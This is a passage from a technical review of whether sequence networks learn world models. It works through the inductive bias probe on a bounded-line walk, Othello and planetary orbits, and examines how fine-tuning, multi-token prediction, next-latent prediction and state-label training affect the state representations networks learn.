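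For the clamped line, it would also help to score the probe separately on walks where the count and the position disagree. The nine-move example ends on 5 while the count is 4, so walks like it would reveal a network that only counts.

### When does a representation count as a world model?

In 2025, Li and colleagues gave names to the conditions that keep a world model from being trivial. A world model is "learned" if it can't be read just as simply from the input, "emergent" if it can't be read just as simply from the output, and "causal" if changing it changes the output accordingly.

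The position in a legal-move walk and the grid walker's position are both linear functions of the moves, so neither can count as learned in any network. Training may still have had an effect, but being able to read the position from the network is no evidence of it. On the clamped line, no linear function of the moves gives the position exactly, so the position can meet the criterion.

The second criterion is easier to meet on the line. With four or more positions, the best next-move probabilities are the same at every inner position, so the output does not determine the exact position. In the first grid variant it nearly does, because at any given step the position is close to a linear function of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The blocked squares help here because they give three different positions the same output.

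The grid-walker study reports no interventions, so it does not show whether the third criterion is met. A natural test would be to add a multiple of the code for "right" to the network's activity and check whether the predictions become those for a square further right.

On the line, such an experiment has to move the walker to or from an end. Changing position 2 to position 3 leaves the correct next-move probabilities the same, so even a network that uses the position perfectly would show no effect. Looking one move further ahead may not help, because a transformer can recount the original moves and undo the change. Testing the inner positions therefore requires a task in which the exact position matters immediately. When Vafa and colleagues gave their networks tasks of this kind, the transfer was weak on the longer lines.

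## Does a trained model rely on the position when it learns a new task?

To make a task in which the exact position matters, researchers can give each position on the line a random label, 0 or 1. They then train a network briefly on some walks labelled by their final position and have it guess the labels of other walks. If positions 2 and 5 have the label 1 and the others have 0, a network that relies on the position will guess well, but one that relies on something else, such as the last few moves, will not.

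In 2025, Vafa and colleagues built the inductive bias probe on this idea. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend examples in one way when the examples allow several. A huge number of rules fit a hundred labelled walks but label the remaining walks differently, so the network's predictions for those walks show which kind of rule it tends to learn.

### From random labels to two scores

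On the line, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Flip a coin for each position to choose its label. Every history, meaning the list of moves so far, gets the label of the position it ends on.
2. Pick 100 histories at random and attach their labels.
3. Fine-tune the trained network on these 100 examples, that is, train it further, now to output a label instead of the next move.
4. Have the fine-tuned network guess the labels of 2,000 histories taken from new walks.
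5. Go back to the original network and repeat with new coin flips, for 100 datasets in all.

A random set of 100 histories almost certainly includes each of the five positions many times. A program given the position for every history could therefore label the new histories without a mistake.

The two scores don't use the correct labels of the new histories. They compare the network's guesses with each other. Let $\phi(x)$ be the position after history $x$, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the guess of the network fine-tuned on dataset $D$. For random pairs of histories, averaged over the datasets, define

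$$A_{\text{same}}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$

$$A_{\text{diff}}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

Vafa and colleagues calculate R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, by rescaling $A_{\text{same}}$, and D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, by rescaling $1-A_{\text{diff}}$. On both scales, 0 means an uninformative network and 1 means a perfect one.

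The rescaling is needed because independent labels agree half the time. A network that flips coins gives two histories on the same position the same guess with probability one half, so for R-IB one half has to become 0. For D-IB, one half has to become 1. Two positions with independent labels share a label half the time, and even a perfect network will then give them the same guess. The linear scales with these end points are

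$$\text{R-IB}=2A_{\text{same}}-1,\qquad \text{D-IB}=2\,(1-A_{\text{diff}}).$$

Neither score means much on its own. A network that always guesses 0 has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while one that guesses at random has an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

An invented case has two positions, six histories and two datasets. In dataset A, position 1 has label 0 and position 2 has label 1. In dataset B, both positions have label 1. The network makes one mistake in each dataset.

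| History | Position | Guess in A | Guess in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| stay, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1 |
| right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| stay, right | 2 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

Six pairs of histories share a position. Four of them agree in dataset A (one pair on position 1 and all three on position 2), and four agree in dataset B, so $A_{\text{same}}$ is 2/3 and R-IB is 1/3. Of the nine pairs on different positions, three agree in dataset A and six in dataset B, so $A_{\text{diff}}$ is 1/2 and D-IB is 1. R-IB is only 1/3 even though the network got ten of its twelve guesses right, because one wrong guess causes disagreement in every same-position pair that includes it.

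It helps to combine the scores. With the scales above,

$$\text{R-IB}+\text{D-IB}-1 = 2\,(A_{\text{same}}-A_{\text{diff}}).$$

This gap is 1 for a perfect network and 0 if the network's predictions agree no more often for histories that end at the same position than for other histories. A network that always guesses 0 or guesses at random therefore has a gap of 0.

### Results on five positions

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to their five trained networks and, for comparison, to networks that learned the labels starting from random weights. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

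| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | Gap, untrained | Gap, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.095 | 0.377 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 | 0.174 | 0.703 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 | 0.031 | 0.437 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 | 0.029 | 0.481 |

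Training to predict the next token in unlabelled walks helped all five networks with a new task. It helped the LSTM most and the transformer least, even though the top predictions of all five had always been legal.

Training made the transformer's guesses depend more on the position, although its scores moved in opposite directions. Its R-IB rose from 0.268 to 0.483, while its D-IB fell from 0.742 to 0.677, which on its own would suggest that it had become worse at telling positions apart. Without training, two histories on the same position got the same guess 63.4% of the time, and two on different positions 62.9% of the time, so the guesses had almost nothing to do with the position. After training, the rates were 74.2% and 66.2%. The guesses had become more uniform overall, which lowers D-IB, but they had also begun to follow the position. The drop in D-IB may also be noise. The paper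 gives an uncertainty of about 0.03 for each score, so if the two sets of runs were independent, the drop is only about one and a half times its own uncertainty.

The rates for the trained LSTM were 89.1% and 54.0%. Even the untrained LSTM, which learned only from 100 labelled histories, had a slightly larger gap than the trained transformer. This is consistent with Ebrahimi and colleagues' results on the ring, where an LSTM needed only a few dozen labelled sequences and a transformer needed thousands. The probe's result on this task therefore depends on both what a network gained from the unlabelled walks and how readily its architecture learns a position from labels.

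### Why do the scores fall on longer lines?

The scores were high on the shortest lines and dropped as Vafa and colleagues increased the number of positions from two to five. The transformer scored lower than the other four models throughout. MIT's article mentions added dimensions, but in it Peter Chang, a co-author of the paper, describes the decline in terms of states. He says the bias towards the true state is pretty good with two or three states and starts to diverge with more.

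Three positions is also the point up to which the next-token partition, the grouping of positions by their legal moves, matches the positions themselves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned these groups instead of the positions. To check, they split D-IB into one score for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves:

| Network (five positions) | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
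|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.740 | 0.844 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 |

All five networks confused positions 2, 3 and 4 with each other more than they confused other pairs of positions, and the paper reports that the difference is statistically significant in every case.

The grouping explains only part of the failure. A network that used only the groups would give positions 2, 3 and 4 identical guesses, so its first score would be 0, but the lowest in the table is 0.626. If each network told the inner positions apart as well as it told the other pairs apart, the transformer's overall D-IB would rise from 0.677 to 0.710, about a tenth of the way to 1, and Mamba's would rise half of the way.

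Grouping positions also doesn't directly lower R-IB, since two histories that end on the same position are always in the same group. A network that relied only on the groups would have an R-IB of 1. Grouping could lower R-IB indirectly, though. In three of the four datasets, positions 2, 3 and 4 don't all have the same label, so a network that groups them has to fit contradictory examples. It may do this by using another feature of the histories, such as their length, which would lead it to treat histories that end on the same position differently.

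Distance could also explain the split. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which share the same legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves are on average more than two steps apart. A network that tends to mix up neighbouring positions would produce the same pattern without having learned anything about legal moves. Comparing the pair 1 and 2 with the pair 2 and 3 would separate the two explanations, because both pairs are one step apart but only 2 and 3 have the same legal moves.

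Some of the fall in R-IB comes from the test itself. With two positions, both coins land the same way half the time. Every labelled example then has the same label, and a network can repeat it for all new histories without using the position. With five positions, this happens in only one dataset in 16. Suppose a network ignores the position, repeats the label when there is only one, and guesses at random otherwise. Its R-IB would be 0.5 on two positions, 0.25 on three, 0.125 on four and 0.06 on five. Its D-IB would fall short of 1 by the same amounts, so the gap would stay at 0. Plotting the gap against the number of positions, for trained and untrained networks, would therefore show the real decline better than the two scores do. Scores on the shortest lines are also noisy. On two positions, the coin flips alone would put a perfect network's D-IB off by about 0.1 in a typical run of 100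 datasets.

Random labels also get harder to learn as the line gets longer, even for a network that stores the position. If it stores the position as a single number, as the counting shortcut does, a linear readout can split the line in at most one place, with 0 on one side and 1 on the other. That covers all 4 labellings of two positions, 6 of the 8 labellings of three, 8 of 16 for four and 10 of 32 for five. For a labelling such as 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the network has to learn a nonlinear function of the stored number during fine-tuning, from 100 examples.

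The decline seems to begin where the next-token partition stops matching the states, but several other things change over the same range. A cleaner experiment would keep five positions and add a few extra tokens, each legal at only one inner position. If the mismatch causes the decline, the scores should recover.

### Othello

Othello has far more states than the line, and most held-out boards have no labelled example. Two versions of the paper report on different Othello networks. In one, the networks trained on 7.7 million tokens, and their top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. In the other, they trained on 20 million games, and their top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. The better predictors did not rely much more on the board. The transformer's R-IB and D-IB were 0.703 and 0.624 after training on 20 million games, compared with 0.668 and 0.593 after training on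 7.7 million tokens.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to write out the whole board. The boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on an incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. They say a network recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the legal next moves. This is better evidence for the next-token partition than the results from the line, because distance along a line can't explain the matching moves.

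A comparison with untrained networks makes the Othello scores harder to interpret. On the 7.7 million tokens, training lowered both of the transformer's scores, R-IB from 0.714 to 0.668 and D-IB from 0.840 to 0.593. This may be because openings that reach the same board contain the same moves in different orders. A transformer with random weights roughly averages its inputs, so it responds similarly to these openings and could score well on them without having learned which discs flip.

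To show that the scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three real questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and which colour has more along the edges. Here training always helped. The transformer's accuracy on the first question was 79.8% without it and 88.9% with it. They then compared accuracy on these tasks with the ratio

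$$\frac{\text{R-IB}}{1-\text{D-IB}}$$

and report correlations of 0.44, 0.75 and 0.54, from which they conclude that networks with a low inductive bias towards the state transfer worse.

The paper reports the size of these correlations but not their sign. Recalculating them from its scores for the ten networks, trained and untrained, gives correlations of the same size that are negative for all three questions, so a higher ratio goes with lower accuracy. The untrained simple recurrent network has the most influence on this result. Its D-IB of 0.987 gives it a ratio of about 18, while no other network reaches 8, and it has the lowest accuracy on two of the three questions. These figures therefore don't support the claim that the probe predicts transfer. This doesn't invalidate the results on the line, where training raised the gap for every network, but it leaves the probe without an independent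 check.

### Planetary orbits

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of coordinates. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the rest of the orbit in Newtonian mechanics.

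The state of an orbit is continuous, so two histories hardly ever share it exactly, and the probe needs a different form. Its labels are random linear functions of the state, and it compares the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that learns from the true state. If the transformer uses the state to generalize from the examples, its outputs for two orbits should be close when the oracle's are close and far apart when the oracle's are far apart. But the transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

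They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it further on 10,000 solar systems and searched automatically for a formula that matched the predicted strengths of the force. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle every time. The individual formulas aren't very informative, since a search of this kind will fit something odd to any set of bad predictions. The differences between samples are more informative, because they suggest that the transformer had no single rule for force.

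Vafa and colleagues got similarly bad results when they trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. They tried this because the star in the earlier data is so heavy that it barely moves, which might have contributed to the first bad results. They also made the task easier by giving the new transformer two labelled points on each orbit and asking only for the rest of that orbit.

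A small additional test used general-purpose language models without fine-tuning. The prompt gave an orbit and the strength of the force at some of the time steps, and the model had to predict the strength at the rest. The formulas fitted to their answers were wrong too, although such models can state Newton's law. The test covered only a few models from 2025 and one kind of prompt, and much stronger models have come out since.

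### Does fine-tuning change what it is supposed to measure?

Fine-tuning alters the network, so a bad result could mean that the network never had the state or that fine-tuning damaged it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for damage. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen network, using 50 test sets of orbits from outside the range of the pretraining data:

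| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 |

The raw coordinates gave a weak result, so it was mostly the network's processing that made the force readable. Fine-tuning hardly changed the early layers but greatly changed activity in the deep layers. Among the units whose weights changed most, the best correlations with a planet's speed and with its distance each dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same.

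This is a serious objection to the orbit result, and it shows at least that a network can fail at a fine-tuned task even when it contains information about the answer. It is less clear how much fine-tuning itself is to blame. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, whereas the pretraining data covered a wide range, and Internò and colleagues trace the loss to this narrowness. On the line, the 100 labelled histories come from the same kind of walks as the pretraining data and cover every position, so there is less reason to expect the same damage. Nobody has reported a comparison with a frozen network for the line.

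Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues trained networks to simulate a supernova, which none of them learned to do well. Linear probes on the frozen networks reached correlations of about 0.2 at most, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71, evidently because it taught the network the answer. Vafa and colleagues guard against this by putting untrained networks through the same procedure. Pretraining can explain only the amount by which a pretrained network outscores an untrained one.

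Yang and Park (2026) give further evidence, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, that fine-tuning can overwrite what a network has learned. They trained 278 transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. They then fine-tuned each transformer on a new task, which was to find the angle between two lines that join cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two. Most networks did well on new unmixed examples, whether or not they could handle mixed ones. The weights of the networks that failed on mixed examples tended to change more during fine-tuning.

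When Yang and Park penalised changes to the network's internal representation of the cities, networks with a poor representation fitted the training task less easily, and success on that task better predicted success on the mixed one. An inductive bias probe with such a penalty would be a compromise between free fine-tuning and a frozen network. The network could still learn a new use for the position, but the penalty would make it harder to replace the position with something else.

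### The recipe, the networks and the choice of state

Vafa and colleagues checked how much the scores depend on the details of fine-tuning, but only on Othello. The scores changed a lot with the number of labelled examples but little with the number of training steps. From 10 to 500 steps, the transformer's R-IB stayed between 0.665 and 0.735.

| Labelled examples | Transformer, R-IB | Transformer, D-IB | LSTM, R-IB | LSTM, D-IB |
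|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.284 | 0.838 | 0.302 |
| 50 | 0.707 | 0.541 | 0.693 | 0.409 |
| 100 | 0.668 | 0.593 | 0.649 | 0.448 |
| 500 | 0.549 | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.457 |

With 10 examples, both networks tend to give the same answer everywhere, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. With 100 examples the transformer has the higher R-IB, and with 500 the LSTM does. The transformer's score of 0.483 on the line therefore reflects both the model and the recipe. More examples might also help the transformer on the line, but the published results don't show whether they would.

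The networks also differ in depth. All have a width of 768, but on the line the simple recurrent network and the LSTM have two layers, the transformer has 12 and the two Mambas have 24. Vafa and colleagues gave the simple recurrent network two layers on the line, instead of the six they used for Othello, because it trained better with two. Perhaps the transformer would also do better with two layers, since two are enough to track even the clamped walk. Depth can't fully explain the differences in results, because both Mambas are deeper than the transformer and beat it easily.

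Some of the differences between architectures may also be due to chance in pretraining. The 278 transformers in Yang and Park's study differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were all within 5% of each other. Yet the share of mixed examples they got right after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. For most of them, repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed mattered much less. Vafa and colleagues describe one pretrained network for each architecture and number of positions, and running 100 datasets on it averages out chance variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. The LSTM's lead over the transformer is probably not due to chance, because it is large and the transformer came last at every length of line. The differences among the simple recurrent network and the two Mambas could easily be. The variation may be smaller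 on the line than in Yang and Park's study, because five positions are a much simpler world than cities.

Another limitation is that the tester has to say what the state is. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that other tests of world models have the same limitation. They suggest trying alternatives, as they did with the next-token partition, and hope for methods that would find a network's own states automatically. On the line, the position is the smallest state that allows perfect prediction, but a network can also predict perfectly with a more detailed one. For example, if it stores the position together with the last move, it may extend a label from a history that reached position 3 by a "right" to others that got there the same way, and less readily to those that got there by a "left". Its R-IB would then be lower even though it has the position exactly. Cleeremans and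 colleagues' larger recurrent networks kept traces of the route in this way and still accepted only valid strings. Running the probe with "position and last move" as the state would be an easy way to test whether a network does this.

### Having the position without using it

Linear probes can recover the Othello board from a trained transformer's activations, and editing the board represented there changes the transformer's moves. The inductive bias probe gives similar networks middling scores. These findings are compatible, because a network can use the board to choose legal moves and still rely on something else when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples.

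Vafa and colleagues would accept that distinction. They write that they are studying the assumptions a pretrained network brings to new data, not what a fixed network contains. They therefore treat the network as a learning algorithm, which takes in a small dataset and produces a new predictor. People mostly use such networks by adapting them to new tasks, so on this view what matters is how they behave after adaptation. Vafa told MIT that the question is not whether the systems are capable of it: "It's just, have they done it so far?" That is a fair defence of the probe as a measure of how a network adapts, but it doesn't support the stronger claim, common in accounts of the orbit experiment, that the network contains no trace of the physics.

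How well a network uses a position it already represents can depend heavily on the new task. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about real cities and found a map of the world in its internal activity. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them, mixed with some of the old data. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also use the new cities in all the other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. The network started with the same map in both cases, so a tester who tried only distances would have concluded that the map was no use for learning about new places.

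There is some evidence that models make more use of a state when they represent it more clearly. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compares transformers trained to solve Rubik's cubes in the ordinary way with transformers also trained to predict the state of the cube. The state was easier to read with linear probes in the transformers trained to predict it. The researchers then replaced the state inside the network with that of another cube, which was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with the original. The transformers trained to predict the state switched to good moves for the substitute cube more often, so they also relied on the state more.

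## Can a change in training make a model keep a compact state?

Training a transformer on the state of a Rubik's Cube made it rely on that state more, but for most data nobody can supply the true state, so researchers have also looked for changes to training that don't need it. Small worlds suit this work because a researcher can keep the data fixed, change only the objective (the quantity that training minimises) or the network's design, and score the result against true states that the network never saw. The main studies used street maps, orbits and puzzles, so their implications for the bounded line have to be inferred.

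Ordinary next-token prediction trains a network only indirectly to represent facts that don't affect the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traced how Othello networks learn such facts. Some of the training signal comes from later predictions that use the facts, and some comes from other computations that share the same weights. The direct signal, which rewards only what helps predict the next token, caused the networks' bias towards grouping boards by their legal next moves. An obvious remedy is to train the network to predict further ahead.

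### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict the second, third and later tokens from the same internal activity, without seeing the tokens in between. On the five-position line, the correct probabilities for the move after next are:

| Current position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 7/18 | 7/18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
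| 4 | 7/18 | 7/18 | 2/9 |
| 5 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

All five rows differ, so a perfect predictor of the second move has to tell positions 2, 3 and 4 apart. But the incentive to do so is weak, because a model that passed only the group "2, 3 or 4" to its second output would lose about 0.017 bits per move, a tenth of what tracking the position saves on the next move. Longer lines also need longer horizons, because their inner positions look alike for more moves.

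Multi-token prediction doesn't need the true state, and it is already common in large language models, partly because the extra predictions speed up text generation. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Teoh also found that part of the method's training signal is mostly noise, because each later token is a single random draw. Replacing that target with the model's own later prediction improved next-token prediction in language models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

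*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawback of multi-token prediction with a small example. The training data contained two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A linear model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E and the training signal from predicting E reached both.

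They saw the same trade-off in transformers trained on routes through random graphs of 100 nodes. Training the models to predict four tokens instead of one made their internal activity more similar across different routes that had reached the same node and had the same destination. The similarity rose from 0.29 to 0.44, but the probability of an illegal next step also rose, from 0.5% to 1.5%.

On the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan, training the model to predict eight tokens hardly changed compression, which measures how well it treats equivalent histories alike. Compression went from 0.108 to 0.114, with an uncertainty of about 0.01 on each figure. Distinction precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real, fell from 0.357 to 0.293.

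Zhong and colleagues then added a penalty that pulls each prediction of the network's future activity towards the activity it later has. With eight tokens, compression rose to 0.143, but distinction precision stayed low at 0.285. One weakness of this penalty is that the network must predict its future activity without being given the moves in between. From position 3 on the line, the walker may go to 2, 3 or 4, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the three resulting activities.

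### Predicting the network's own next activity

Next-latent prediction avoids this problem by supplying the next token. Let $h_t$ be the activity of the transformer's final layer after token $t$. During training, Teoh and colleagues add a small network $f$ that predicts the next activity from the present one and the token $x_{t+1}$:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=h_t+f(h_t,x_{t+1}).$$

The full loss has three parts:

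$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{token}}+\lambda_h\,\mathcal L_{\text{activity}}+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first part of the loss is the usual next-token loss. The second measures the distance between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the true $h_{t+1}$. The third compares the token probabilities the output layer computes from each. In the second part, training treats the true $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target, because otherwise the transformer could reduce the loss by making all its activations alike. The small network can also run for several steps, taking its own predictions as input. After training, the small network is no longer needed, and the transformer works as before.

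If the first two parts reach their optimum, $h_t$ must be a belief state, which is enough to predict everything that follows. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. The second-to-last activity is enough to predict the last token, because the next-token loss is optimal. If $h_{t+1}$ is enough to predict everything after it, then so is $h_t$, because $h_t$ gives the probabilities of the next token, and $h_t$ and that token together give $h_{t+1}$.

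In a language with only two sequences, ACA and BCB, a plain transformer can have the same final-layer activity after A as after B. Next-latent prediction prevents this, because the small network would otherwise predict the same activity after AC as after BC, where the correct next tokens differ. By the same argument, positions 2 and 3 on the line must have different activity, since moving left from each leads to places with different legal moves. The argument holds for lines of any length, even when the small network predicts only one step ahead.

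However, the proof doesn't guarantee a compact state. A network that stored the number of "rights" and the number of "lefts" separately would also meet both conditions, because the small network could add one to the matching count. Two histories that end on position 3 could then produce quite different activity. The fixed size of $h_t$ and the simplicity of the small network may favour a more compact state, but only experiments can show whether they do.

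Teoh and colleagues trained transformers with 88 million parameters on the 91 million random walks through Manhattan. They trained each network for six passes over the data, and the three that predict beyond the next token were trained to predict eight extra steps. In the joint version of multi-token prediction, each later prediction also takes the tokens in between as input.

| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Effective dimensions | Valid routes with detours |
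|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

The effective dimensions are roughly the number of independent directions that the activity uses. The detour test again replaced 75% of the turns.

Next-latent prediction scored best or joint best on every measure, but its lead in compression is modest, and the figures have no margins of error. Multi-token prediction did as well on detours and used about as few dimensions, but its compression was no better than ordinary training's. Low-dimensional activity therefore doesn't mean that a model gives equivalent histories the same continuations.

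The baseline of 0.65 is higher than the 0.50 in the original taxi study. Longer training may have helped, but Teoh and colleagues also tested only destinations within 50 moves, while the original study tested destinations within 100. Beckmann and colleagues found that compression falls sharply as destinations get further away, so the two baselines aren't comparable.

In an ablation on a puzzle where four numbers must be combined by arithmetic to reach a target, the part of the loss that predicts activity raised accuracy more than the part that compares token probabilities. Accuracy was 33.1% with ordinary training, 38.2% with the comparison of token probabilities added, 50.7% with the prediction of activity added instead, and 54.8% with both.

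Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track the order of five objects over 12 rearrangements, then tested them on 36. The transformers failed on the longer sequences, with or without next-latent prediction. Surprisingly, the small recurrent network that is usually thrown away was more than 95% accurate when it was started from the transformer's activity after the first token and then run alone. It had learned a rule for updating the state one step at a time, although its training never required it to run for more than one step.

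Next-latent prediction doesn't need the true state, although in the rearrangement task the training answers were the true orders. The method has also been tested on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where it raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2% but made next-token prediction slightly worse. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) later used the one-step version.

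The bounded line would be a good test, but the paper doesn't include it. In the inductive bias probe, the transformer's predictions tracked the position much less closely than the LSTM's. If this is because nothing makes a transformer carry a compact state forward, training the same network on the same walks with next-latent prediction should narrow the gap.

### Changing how a network sees an orbit

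Vafa and colleagues' orbit transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but did badly when fine-tuned to predict force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that it failed because of how the data were presented and how much of the past the network had access to.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token starts with a random code, so at first the codes for neighbouring places are no more alike than those for distant ones. In the released network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these codes with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. In experiments on simple waves, fewer tokens or more data gave a better map.

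Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as numbers and trained it to output numbers. Using numbers keeps nearby places close together, but small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, and the simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks using numbers made smaller errors than those using tokens at every amount of training data.

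Even then, the network didn't represent force precisely until the researchers limited it to the last two positions. The $R^2$ of linear probes changed as follows:

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with 100 Keplerian, after Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions. They speculate that the Newtonian one would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

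This is good evidence that a network's design affects which quantities it represents, but it doesn't show that the Keplerian network lacked the state. In these simulations, an ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the future as fully as the planet's position and velocity do, so the two networks may hold the same state in different forms.

The reading of force also needs some care. When the time between positions is short, the force on the planet is roughly proportional to

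$$r_{t+1}-2r_t+r_{t-1},$$

where $r_t$ is its position at step $t$. A network that has two positions and predicts the third accurately has therefore nearly computed the direction and strength of the force already. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used linear probes to judge success, whereas Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their network to predict force, so it is still unclear whether the new network would pass the original test.

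None of these changes requires labels for the true state, but limiting the network to two positions requires knowing what the state consists of. Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not the mass of the star, which was the same in all the new simulations and varied in the original data. If the star's mass were unknown, a network given only two positions would lack part of the state.

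The study didn't use the bounded line, where the same limit would be harmful. The walker's moves show only changes in position, unlike a planet's coordinates, which show where it is. After "right, right", the walker may be on position 3, 4 or 5, and a model needs the earlier moves to tell which.

### Training on the true state

When the true state is available, the simplest remedy is to train the network to report it. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* tested this on 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes, using transformers that learned to produce a shortest solution for a scrambled cube. Some transformers first learned to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence. Others learned to predict the colours and the solution together.

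The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the network tried each cube several times and training favoured the attempts that solved it. The table gives the share of 3×3×3 cubes solved with at most three moves more than necessary, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
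| Cube states first, then solutions | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Cube states and solutions together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

The first and last rows give the cleanest comparison, because both used the same cubes and solutions and differed only in the extra labels. Those labels gave a lead of 11 points before reinforcement learning and nearly 13 after it. Most of the benefit therefore came before reinforcement learning, although that stage also helped the networks trained on cube states more.

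The researchers then varied only the amount of practice on cube states, across 41 versions for each size of cube. Networks with more readable states tended to gain more from reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.80 on the smaller cube and 0.35 on the larger. Leaving out the versions with the least readable states raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. But extra practice may also improve a network in other ways, so the correlations don't prove that the clearer state caused the gain. When a fixed amount of data was split between practice on cube states and training on solutions, accuracy was highest with about an eighth of the data used for cube states, at least in the longest training runs.

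Adding state labels to training doesn't always help. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess networks to report the board as well as predict the next move. For networks trained on 10 million random games, their strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 97.6% of games with the board-report training and 97.2% without it. In the last layer, the changes that would improve the board report were almost unrelated to those that would improve the next-move prediction, so the network could learn to report the board without using that report to choose moves.

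The difference may come from how much of the state each task requires. A good move on a Rubik's Cube depends on most of the cube, while whether a chess move is legal usually depends on a few squares. Predicting the next move on the line is more like chess, since positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves. Training on labels for the exact position might teach a network to report that position but not to use it for anything else.

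This remedy requires the true state, as does a scratchpad that lists the state after every move. For a walk on a line, a short program can compute that state. Liu, Ash and colleagues successfully trained transformers on the true positions of the clamped walk, but reporting the position was the whole task, so their result doesn't show whether those networks would also use the position to learn something new.

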